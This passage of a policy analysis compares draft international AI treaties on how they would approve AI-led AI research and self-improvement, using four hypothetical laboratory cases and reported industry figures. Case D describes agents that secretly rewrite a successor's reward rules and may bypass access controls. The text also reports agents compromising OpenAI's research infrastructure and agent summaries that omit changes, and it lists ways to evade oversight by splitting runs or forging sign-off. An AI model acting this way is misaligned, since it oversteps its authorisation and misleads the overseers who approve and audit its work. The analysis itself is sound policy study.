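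The version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the same council and thresholds and refers readers to the longer paper for the draft articles. In its summary, MIRI adds that the council might "perhaps ultimately" consist of the two countries alone.

| | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | ISIA | Coalition, served by the CTB |
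| Executive Council | Fifteen states | United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority | Both countries must agree |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval | No approval |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report to the ISIA, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | Report to the CTB, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
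| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |
| Exceptions to the training limits | Two-thirds vote of the council | CTB, subject to either country's veto |

### Permission to train

Suppose a laboratory in Brazil wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP under the November agreement. The Brazilian government reports the run to the CTB beforehand and gives CTB staff access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China visit the facility and check that the code uses only techniques on the CTB's whitelist. Both must approve in writing before training starts, and either can refuse or demand changes. The CTB also approves in advance a set of small modifications the laboratory may make during the run. It can ask for copies of the model at intermediate stages and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

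For training, this procedure covers most of what an approval clause has to settle: who approves, when, on what evidence and how the work can be stopped. It also covers some self-improvement, because both drafts define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including self-play, in which a model learns from games or tasks it sets itself. If a model retrained itself with 10^23 FLOP, the run would therefore need the two inspectors' approval, even if no person had designed it.

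The September treaty is more lenient. If the ISIA does not respond to a report within 30 days, the laboratory may proceed. The ISIA can extend the deadline as often as it likes, although a government may appeal against excessive delay. The ISIA may also deny a run if its staff do not get enough access to the data, so the commentary's description of the rule as "reporting but not approval" is not quite right. If an overworked ISIA neither responded nor extended the deadline, the run could go ahead, whereas under the November agreement the same backlog would delay it indefinitely.

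The limit for *post-training* (any training after a model's initial training) is lower in both drafts, at 10^23 FLOP. This limit mainly concerns models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of them have published weights, so states could not stop people from using them but could still prevent large modifications.

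The definitions do not specify whether successive rounds of post-training count together. If an AI retrained itself in twenty rounds of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, every round would stay below the level at which monitoring begins, but the total of 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP would be well over the limit. Because the limit applies to a "post-training run", the developer could argue that each round counts separately, as it could with small improvements under the Global Call's FAQ.

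### A presumption with two conditions

Article II of the If Anyone Builds It draft counts AI development as an attempt to create superintelligence if it is both "not explicitly authorized by the ISIA" and in violation of the training limits in Article IV. The November text substitutes the CTB for the ISIA. Under either version of this sentence, unauthorized development that stays within the limits does not count as such an attempt.

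A laboratory is presumed to want superintelligence only if it exceeds the limits without permission. The presumption doesn't cover a laboratory with permission for a run above 10^24 FLOP, which is over the ordinary limit, or one that trains small models within the limits without asking anyone.

The presumption is meant to settle the question of intent. Article I forbids states to "seek to develop" superintelligence, but a laboratory's aim is hard to prove. Under the presumption, a company that secretly trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could not defend itself simply by saying it had wanted a better customer service agent.

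Article XII of the November agreement lets a state take Protective Actions against anyone when credible evidence shows activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. A laboratory over the limits is presumed to have that aim. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizing computers and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware.

An unreported run of 10^23 FLOP breaks Article IV's reporting duty, but it is unclear whether it violates "the limits described in Article IV". The presumption applies if "limits" includes the conditions for training in the monitored range, but not if it means only the numerical bans. The narrower reading seems more natural to me, but a government looking for grounds to intervene would be less inclined to accept it. A final treaty would need to specify which is meant.

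### Research below the limits

Article IV requires no permission for AI-led research that stays under the training limits. Both drafts let anyone keep an unmonitored cluster with the computing power of sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI training. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. It takes about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so in a year an AI agent could use it for some fifty runs just below the monitoring threshold, or for thousands of smaller experiments. The agent could compare training methods on small models, find a better one and pass it on to a laboratory with permission for a larger run.

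The September treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* covers AI self-improvement through its rules on research. Article VIII restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier (most advanced) models if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. The restriction applies regardless of how much compute the research uses or who does it. An AI agent that discovered a better training algorithm on a single computer would be doing Restricted Research, just as an engineer would.

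The treaty's definition of restricted methods excludes any that leave a model's parameters unchanged, "such as prompting". The treaty therefore probably does not cover an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code around a fixed model. Such an agent performs no training run and may use no restricted method. The commentary on the November draft says the ban should cover advances in the algorithms for running models as well as for training them, but the corresponding item in the November article mentions only training methods.

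The November article is also narrower. It restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. A better training method is restricted only if it would increase capabilities "significantly" toward superintelligent performance or reduce the necessary computation "dramatically". The agreement permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. A laboratory whose agent made many small improvements could argue that none was dramatic. The Global Call has the same weakness, but MIRI's drafts at least specify who decides such disputes.

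That job belongs to the Research Controls division, which has a representative from every member state. It classifies all Restricted Research as Controlled or Banned. Governments must monitor Controlled Research and make it available to the division for review, but researchers don't need prior consent. Nobody may carry out Banned Research, and states may not fund, host, teach or publish it.

The division would therefore usually approve AI-led research through classification. A laboratory could ask it to move a type of project from Banned to Controlled, and if the division agreed, the work could begin. The approval would cover every laboratory in the member states and have no expiry date. The division could reverse it later, but laboratories would already have the results of any research done in the meantime.

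Neither draft gives the division a voting rule or specifies how to treat research it has not yet classified. In the November text, Article VIII lets the CTB change the research categories through the process in Article III, but Article III does not list Article VIII among the articles open to ordinary technical changes. Article III includes research boundaries only among the urgent changes that the Director-General can make for thirty days.

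A government that wanted to stop AI-led research outside these categories could try arguing from the general duty in *Article I* of If Anyone Builds It, which forbids states to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Treaty". The phrase "as described in this Treaty" weakens that argument because it refers back to the specific articles. The drafts do not list automated AI research as a dangerous AI activity, but the authority could add it, since the definitions let it elaborate the list.

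### AI systems as researchers

The articles on training, chip use and restricted research never mention an AI system as a possible researcher. In the surrounding explanations, Scher and colleagues write that they want to halt progress before anyone creates AI that could automate AI research. If such a system already existed, they argue, governments would have to control what people used it for as well as what they trained, which would require much more invasive monitoring.

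The agreement is therefore designed more to prevent automated AI research than to supervise it. A company that already had a model capable of automating AI research when the agreement took effect could keep running it. The limits would restrict further training, and Article VIII would restrict some of the research, but the company would not need permission just to give the model research tasks.

Inspectors would have trouble noticing when it did. Article VII lets them use cameras, power measurements, declarations of what the chips are doing, and repeat runs to check those declarations. Much of this is meant to distinguish training from *inference*, which is running a model that already exists. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables can largely prevent it. Slow cables would not prevent an agent from designing experiments, because that is inference,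 like answering a customer's question.

The researchers acknowledge this problem. In August 2025, they judged that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence, which made monitoring easier. That judgment is now more than a year old, and they warned that verification would become harder the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement.

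Under Article VII, if the CTB cannot get enough assurance that hardware is not being used for prohibited activities, the operator must switch it off. The article gives large-scale training as its example of a prohibited activity, while MIRI's summary mentions "prohibited training or research". Under the summary's wording, a data center might have to shut down because the CTB could not tell whether its models were answering customers or improving training algorithms.

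The checks on research depend heavily on tracking people. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. If AI agents could do the researchers' work, a laboratory could expand its research without hiring anyone, and officials would learn much less from employment records. Auditors and whistleblowers would still be useful.

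### Who can grant an exception

The international authority grants exceptions to the training limits. The September treaty requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council (ten of fifteen votes). In the November agreement, the CTB can grant an exception unless the United States or China vetoes it. Both drafts mention safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and allow other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exception can permit training above 10^24 FLOP or create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored range.

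These exceptions do not lift a ban on research. If a laboratory wanted an AI to develop new training methods and test them in a very large run, it would need an exception for the run and a favorable classification for the research. Neither its managers nor its national government could grant either, although the government could impose stricter rules.

An exception is most tempting for research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some people at AI companies hope to automate this research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve such hard problems, and that systems capable enough to solve them might themselves be misaligned. They concede that the plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but call it "an irresponsible gamble". Their agreement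 would still allow the CTB to approve such a project.

### Treaties that mainly limit computation

Other proposals limit the scale of AI development without requiring approval for self-improvement as such. In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose banning the development of AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. States would also negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the treaty. Such a cap applies to a training run whether an AI or an engineer designed it, so an AI could lead the research on every system below the cap.

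Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a more flexible treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Development above a compute threshold would require strict oversight, including audits of models, information security and company governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The network's power is mainly to block development, so AI-led research could continue until the auditors found a reason to stop it.

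A limit on computation also weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years can achieve what would have taken *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP at the start. With a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP and gains of 3x a year, a run at the cap after two years would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. If AI agents sped up the research so that the yearly gain became 6x, it would match a run of 36 × 10^24 FLOP.

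| | Gains of 3x a year | Gains of 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a 10^24 FLOP run after two years, in terms of the original algorithms | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Cap needed after two years to keep abilities at the original level | About 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | About 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Time until a 10^22 FLOP run can match an original 10^24 FLOP run | About 4.2 years | About 2.6 years |

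The last row is the most worrying for MIRI's drafts. Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, so within a few years a laboratory could train a model as capable as those the drafts originally banned without telling anyone. The calculation assumes steady progress, but progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about 7.2. The authority would have little warning of another such discovery.

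This is why MIRI restricts research as well as training. Its researchers say they dislike restricting research, but that limiting only computation would let AI improve through better algorithms. Research restrictions that worked perfectly would largely stop the gains in the table, but if they worked only partly, somebody would have to keep lowering the thresholds.

In both MIRI drafts, the Director-General can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The September treaty requires only a majority for approval, so no single state can block it. Under the November agreement, the United States or China could restore the old threshold by withholding consent. A government whose own laboratories had found a more efficient algorithm would have a reason to do that.

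### The Outer Space Treaty's named authorizer

A treaty can assign the power to approve an activity in one sentence. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 provides that the activities of non-governmental entities in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". A company that wants to launch a satellite therefore needs a government's consent, and that government must continue to supervise it. States also bear international responsibility for what their companies do in space.

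The clause does not define which state is "appropriate" when a company from one country launches from another, so lawyers argue about which government must authorize the launch. But it does require authorization from a government, while the Beijing statement and the Global Call's FAQ leave open whether any government has to give approval.

Scher and colleagues cite the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent for rules on amendment and withdrawal. The treaty's authorization clause would also suit automated AI research. States could agree that private automated research requires authorization and continuing supervision by the state where the laboratory operates. Requiring continuing supervision would make it hard to rely on a single approval for a whole year's work.

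Such a clause would let national governments decide, and a government eager for investment might authorize everything. MIRI's drafts avoid this for large training runs, which no member state can permit alone. But the older treaty is clearer about AI-led research below the limits, because MIRI's drafts specify who authorizes that research only if it counts as Restricted Research.

### Objections and replies

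The obvious objection is that the United States and China will not sign. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not yet exist. Because they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction should justify a halt, they argue that political will could appear if leaders came to understand the danger. MIRI adds that a crisis or a surge of public support could change this quickly. It proposes to begin with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of major training runs. These steps are more realistic, but advance notice of training runs gives the other country no right to block them, so developers would still decide for themselves during most of the process MIRI describes.

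Another objection is that the plan gives too much power to too few governments. In the Brazilian example, two foreign inspectors can stop a run that Brazil's own government supports. Brazil may recommend amendments, but the Executive Council need not adopt them, and an amendment takes effect once the council's members agree. If Brazil withdraws, it must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it remains subject to Protective Actions.

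The drafters answer that the council reflects existing power and can admit more members. They expect other states to join once they understand the risks, partly for security and access to AI infrastructure. These arguments give the two countries more reason to accept the arrangement than they give Brazil. The September treaty would give smaller states more say, but the United States and China would have to accept decisions even when they are outvoted.

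Critics also worry about authoritarianism at home, because governments would track chips, monitor training and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but reply that the present course is worse because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral controls. Their comparison carries some weight against doing nothing, but less against a treaty with weaker surveillance. Their case against such a treaty depends on their view that a less demanding plan would fail to prevent superintelligence.

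A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requires the consensus of the two-member council. If China suspected that an American laboratory was hiding Banned Research, the United States could block the inspection, and China could likewise block an inspection of a Chinese laboratory. Each could also prevent the council from finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the September treaty, a majority of the fifteen members could order the inspection.

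The November agreement relies on national intelligence services and whistleblowers to make up for this. They would have a good chance of noticing a large project with many staff and chips, but the drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be harder to find. If the council were deadlocked, a state with credible evidence could still impose sanctions or take Protective Actions by itself. The council would review these measures afterwards, and its two members would have to agree on whether they were justified, even if one member had attacked the other.

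## Four cases of AI-led research judged under each text

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their own research AI does. The figures are self-reported and each measures something different, but they give a rough picture of the work that an approval clause would govern if it became law now.

### What the developers report

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, as of May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code being added to the company's codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative, because the tracing has gaps and people did not write all of the remaining lines by hand. With scripts and experimental code included, its leaders have estimated 90 percent or more. Engineers now mostly direct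 and review the work. These percentages do not measure Claude's share of the research, because a line that fixes a billing page would count as much as a line that implements a new training method.

A second figure comes closer to measuring research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research and development AI itself performs. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task while a human supervises, which is level 4 on the research group Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction, and more than 90 percent of the work is at level 3 or above.

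No work that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an AI at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a human. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

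OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, choose which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system. They intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even so, by mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the research organization.

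METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had unusually good access to Anthropic when it examined the company's research from August to October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. Most of that came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

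The first three cases below are therefore close to what these companies already do. In every case, a laboratory is training a successor to its current model, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The most advanced models take far more, but MIRI's November agreement would ban runs that large outright, so the question of whose approval it would require arises only for smaller runs.

### Case A: engineers review all of the model's code

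The current model writes most of the training code for its successor, and an engineer reads every change before it enters the codebase.

The Beijing clause permits this because the engineer gives the explicit human approval and assistance it requires. The clause restricts what a system is *able* to do, so the laboratory should also make it impossible for the model to add code without her. A log naming the reviewer of each change would prove her consent, and the settings that block unreviewed changes would prove that the model needed it. Her consent would also satisfy the Global Call's example, though the laboratory may not need it there, since the example covers only systems that improve themselves.

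A Narrow Path probably forbids the same work. It bars AI from a major role in improving AIs, and nobody can waive the ban. The model wrote most of the training code, which is hard to describe as a minor contribution. The log that protects the laboratory under the Beijing clause would be evidence against the laboratory here, because it shows how much the model wrote. The laboratory could reply that the engineers had the ideas and the model only turned them into code, but it would need design notes from before the model started to support that claim.

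Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would check that the code used only approved techniques, no matter who wrote it. Their written approval would be the record.

This case leaves out Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer, which reads proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human review has become a bottleneck at the company, which is a reason to accept some changes on the automated review alone, with no human approval.

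### Case B: agents experiment for weeks on one signature

A research manager signs a form that lets a group of agents look for better training methods. For several weeks, the agents choose the experiments, run them and decide what to try next.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project with much of this structure. Its agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The score was based on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

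The manager's signature counts as explicit approval under the Beijing clause, but the agents may not need it for most of their work. The clause covers the creation of AI systems of similar or greater ability, and experiments on small models produce only weaker systems. Approval would be necessary when the agents used a result to upgrade themselves, or when the laboratory trained the successor. It is doubtful that the manager has also given assistance, since she only set the goal.

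Under the Global Call's example, her signature covers any significant changes the agents make to themselves, and improvements made only to the successor need no consent. A Narrow Path forbids the project because choosing and running the experiments is a major role under any interpretation.

The MIRI agreement requires no approval for an experiment below 10^22 FLOP, but it may still restrict the research. If the international Research Controls division had banned this kind of work, the manager could not permit it. If the division had classed it as Controlled, the government would have to monitor it, but the agents could start without anyone's prior consent. The laboratory would need the division's classification and a log of how much computation each run used. The successor would still need the inspectors' approval.

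### Case C: the model writes the lessons and marks the answers

Engineers design a process in which the current model writes practice problems and then grades the successor's answers. The successor learns from the grades.

The Beijing clause clearly permits this, because engineers built the process and one of them starts the run. Her launch order would prove approval, and the history of the design work would prove assistance. But the engineers approved only the process and not the grades the model gives. If the model tends to reward confident answers over correct ones, its successor will learn to sound confident without anyone having chosen that.

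The Global Call's example does not cover this case, because a model that teaches another is not improving itself. If the laboratory used the same problems and grades to retrain the current model, the example would apply and a human would have to authorize the retraining.

Under A Narrow Path, the laboratory and the regulator would argue about the word "major". The laboratory would say that people did the research and the model supplied material. The regulator would reply, more persuasively, that the grades determine what the successor learns, which gives the model about as large a role as it could have. ControlAI's British bill also lists generating training data as a research activity, but would allow it if a person approved each material stage.

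The MIRI agreement counts self-play and similar methods as training. The inspectors would therefore have to approve the run, and international staff would have access to the data, including the problems the model wrote. Machine grading would also have to be on the list of approved techniques.

### Case D: agents change the successor's training without permission

The laboratory asks agents to fix crashes during the successor's training run. The agents fix the crashes, but they also rewrite the rules that determine which answers earn a reward, without anyone's authorization.

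OpenAI has disclosed a related failure. In July 2026, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. OpenAI does not report that the agents altered a successor.

The Beijing clause forbids the change if it makes the successor more capable. The laboratory arguably breached the clause earlier, when it gave the agents the means to make such a change by themselves. If the new rules leave the successor's abilities as they were but make it more inclined to do what the agents prefer, the red line on self-improvement might not apply, because humans approved the successor's creation and the agents have not *improved* it. The Beijing red lines on power and deception might still apply.

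Read literally, the Global Call's example doesn't cover the case, because the agents changed another model. The organizers surely did not intend to exclude it.

A Narrow Path forbids the change because rewriting the reward rules is a major contribution. If the agents bypassed access controls to do it, they would also breach ControlAI's condition against AI systems that can break out of their environment.

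Under the MIRI agreement, which is the clearest on this case, any change beyond the small modifications approved before the run is a violation, whether an engineer or an agent made it. Comparing the approved code with the code that ran would reveal such a change.

The manager may then find that the altered successor is better than the one she ordered, and sign a form approving the change afterwards. The Beijing clause and the Global Call's example forbid improvement *without* approval, which suggests that approval has to come first, but neither sets a deadline for it. Under the MIRI agreement, her late approval would have no effect.

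### The verdicts compared

| Case | Beijing clause | Global Call's example | A Narrow Path | MIRI's November agreement | Record that would prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Engineers review all of the model's code | Allowed with the reviewing engineer's consent | Allowed; her consent is enough, if the example applies | Probably forbidden; nobody can consent | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve the run | Review log with names; for MIRI, the inspectors' approval |
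| B. Agents experiment for weeks on one signature | Allowed with the manager's consent, if setting a goal is assistance | Allowed with the manager's consent | Forbidden; nobody can consent | Depends on how Research Controls classifies the work | Signed approval with its scope; for MIRI, the classification and a log of computation |
| C. The model writes and grades the training material | Allowed with the consent of the engineer who starts the run | Not covered, unless the model retrains itself | Disputed, probably forbidden | Allowed if the inspectors approve the run and the technique | Launch order and design history; for MIRI, the inspectors' approval |
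| D. Agents change training without permission | Forbidden if the successor improves | Not covered, read literally | Forbidden; nobody can consent | Forbidden | None; a comparison of approved and actual code would prove the breach |

The verdicts differ because the texts use different criteria. Under the Beijing clause and the Global Call's example, the verdict depends on whether a human consented. Under A Narrow Path, it depends on how much of the work the AI did, and under the MIRI agreement, on the amount of computation and the kind of research. A manager's approval can therefore make self-improvement permissible under the first two texts but has no effect under the other two.

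Whether A Narrow Path or the MIRI agreement is stricter depends on the case. If people did all the research for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, A Narrow Path's ban on AIs improving AIs would not apply, but the MIRI agreement would forbid the run. If an agent spent a month making small improvements to training methods on a single computer, A Narrow Path would forbid the work, while the MIRI agreement would probably allow it. A legislature that wanted to stop both would need a limit on training compute as well as a ban on AIs improving AIs.

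### Standing approval, delegated approval and approval by summary

Even where a human's consent is enough, it can be a very weak check. In case B, the manager consents before anyone knows what the agents will try. People drift into this kind of standing approval without meaning to evade anything, because they step in less when the tool works. Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions in its own staff's sessions with its coding agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* also reports that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often. A legislature could limit how long an approval lasts and what it covers. For example, the manager might permit two weeks of experiments with the training data, on models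 below a stated size, with a new signature required for anything else.

Approval may become more careful if the manager delegates it to an engineer who knows the system better than she does, but no human has decided if she leaves it to software. At Anthropic, around 30,000 agents were at work at any given time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it happened. According to Raj, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 20,000. A company might claim that whoever switched on the monitor had approved everything it let through, which would make one person's decision count as approval of a billion others.

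A second system at Anthropic checks the agents' work afterwards, which may be a good way to raise alarms but cannot count as approval. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and humans see about 50 of them. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. Humans therefore see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts through this process.

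People also delegate within a single task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise. The people best qualified to judge a change to a training method may therefore be the ones who leave most of its details to the model. A rule could list the decisions that a named person must make herself, such as any change to the reward rules.

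A manager who read only a summary written by the agents could sign every morning, delegate nothing and still not know what she was approving. In case D, the summary might mention the crashes and omit the new reward rules. Companies already depend on AI to judge AI's work. In Anthropic's figures, a Claude model decides whether a Claude session succeeded, and OpenAI uses an automated classifier for the same purpose. One Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realized they no longer knew what they had been doing. To fix this, the manager would need evidence that the agents cannot edit, such as the code that ran or test results from a separate team.

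Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a law required the manager to sign every day instead of once, she would have many more summaries to read and less time for each.

### Co-improvement as a test of "assistance"

The Beijing clause requires human assistance as well as approval but sets no minimum for that assistance. Weston and Foerster's idea of co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together and the people come to understand more, could supply one. By that standard, a person would count as having assisted only if she contributed to the research and could explain its results.

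The engineers in case A would pass if they followed the code they reviewed. The people in case C would pass when they designed the process, but perhaps not a few months later if nobody had looked at the grades since. The manager in case B would fail, and so would the people behind Anthropic's April project, who chose a problem and wrote the scoring rules. If pressing a start button counts as assistance, the people in all four cases would pass.

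A more recent example would be hard to defend even under a loose standard. In a November 2026 video for prospective investors, transcribed by Willison (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that a Claude model had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with "basically no human intervention". Such work used to take dozens of engineers months. Somebody evidently asked for the work, so there was approval. But if getting itself to run on new chips counts as a system improving itself, it did so with hardly any human assistance. A company courting investors has a reason to play down the human part, but a regulator could still cite the remark against it.

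Human help still seems useful. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done, without showing them what happened next. Another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's choice 64 percent of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. A laboratory that removed people from these decisions would avoid some mistakes but lose many sound choices.

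The obvious argument against co-improvement as a legal test is that it would hold back research. The agents in the April project did far better than the two researchers, and a laboratory that had to involve people in every experiment would work more slowly. But nobody in that project tested a mixed team, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Understanding is also difficult to measure. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems such as the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A survey that asked researchers whether they understood their agents' work would probably have the same problems. Counting interventions is easier, but the count falls as models get better, and a laboratory would then have to interrupt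 its agents needlessly to stay within the law. Asking a researcher to explain a sample of recent changes to an outside examiner would be slower but much harder to fake.

### Good-faith gaps and evasions

A laboratory could obey these texts and still do a lot of AI-led research. Its lawyers could conclude in good faith that the Global Call's example lets a model write the lessons for its successor, that the Beijing clause requires no approval for experiments on small models, and that the MIRI agreement has no rule against asking an existing model for research ideas. These readings follow from the wording, so a legislature that wanted to rule them out would have to change it.

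Research also shifts toward work that a rule doesn't restrict. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI placed tighter security restrictions on work with its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power it allocated to models of that class fell by a further 59.2 percent in the training workloads it analyzed, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers finding other uses for the computers, which they could do without breaking a rule. A law that required approval for agents that change themselves, but not for agents that build a successor, would probably cause a similar shift.

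Evasion means hiding or rearranging work to escape a rule that plainly covers it. A laboratory might split one training run into ten to stay under a threshold, have engineers retype the model's code so that the log shows human authors, or write a script that signs the manager's name. Legitimate work can look the same from outside. One laboratory might run small experiments because they cost less, while another runs them because nobody inspects them. A useful test is whether the laboratory would describe the practice to the regulator in the words its staff use among themselves.

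### Who would see the records

A log of approvals is useful only if the agents cannot alter it. Agents that had compromised a laboratory's research infrastructure, as OpenAI's did in July, might also be able to change a log stored there. The laboratory would have to keep the log on a separate system and preferably give a copy to someone outside the laboratory.

An outsider who sees the records may not be able to publish them. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Approval records would contain the same kind of information, since a request to test a training method describes the method. A regulator would therefore need a legal right to read them in confidence, and the public would have to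 rely on the regulator's conclusions.

Statistics are easier to publish than these records but can't replace them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI research has become automated and whether oversight is keeping up, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. A government could learn from such figures that a laboratory depended heavily on its agents, but not whether anyone had agreed to a particular change.

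Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It says they would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics like the 26 percent figure. With that access, they could probably also check who approved an experiment and what that person read beforehand, but Anthropic has not listed this among their tasks.
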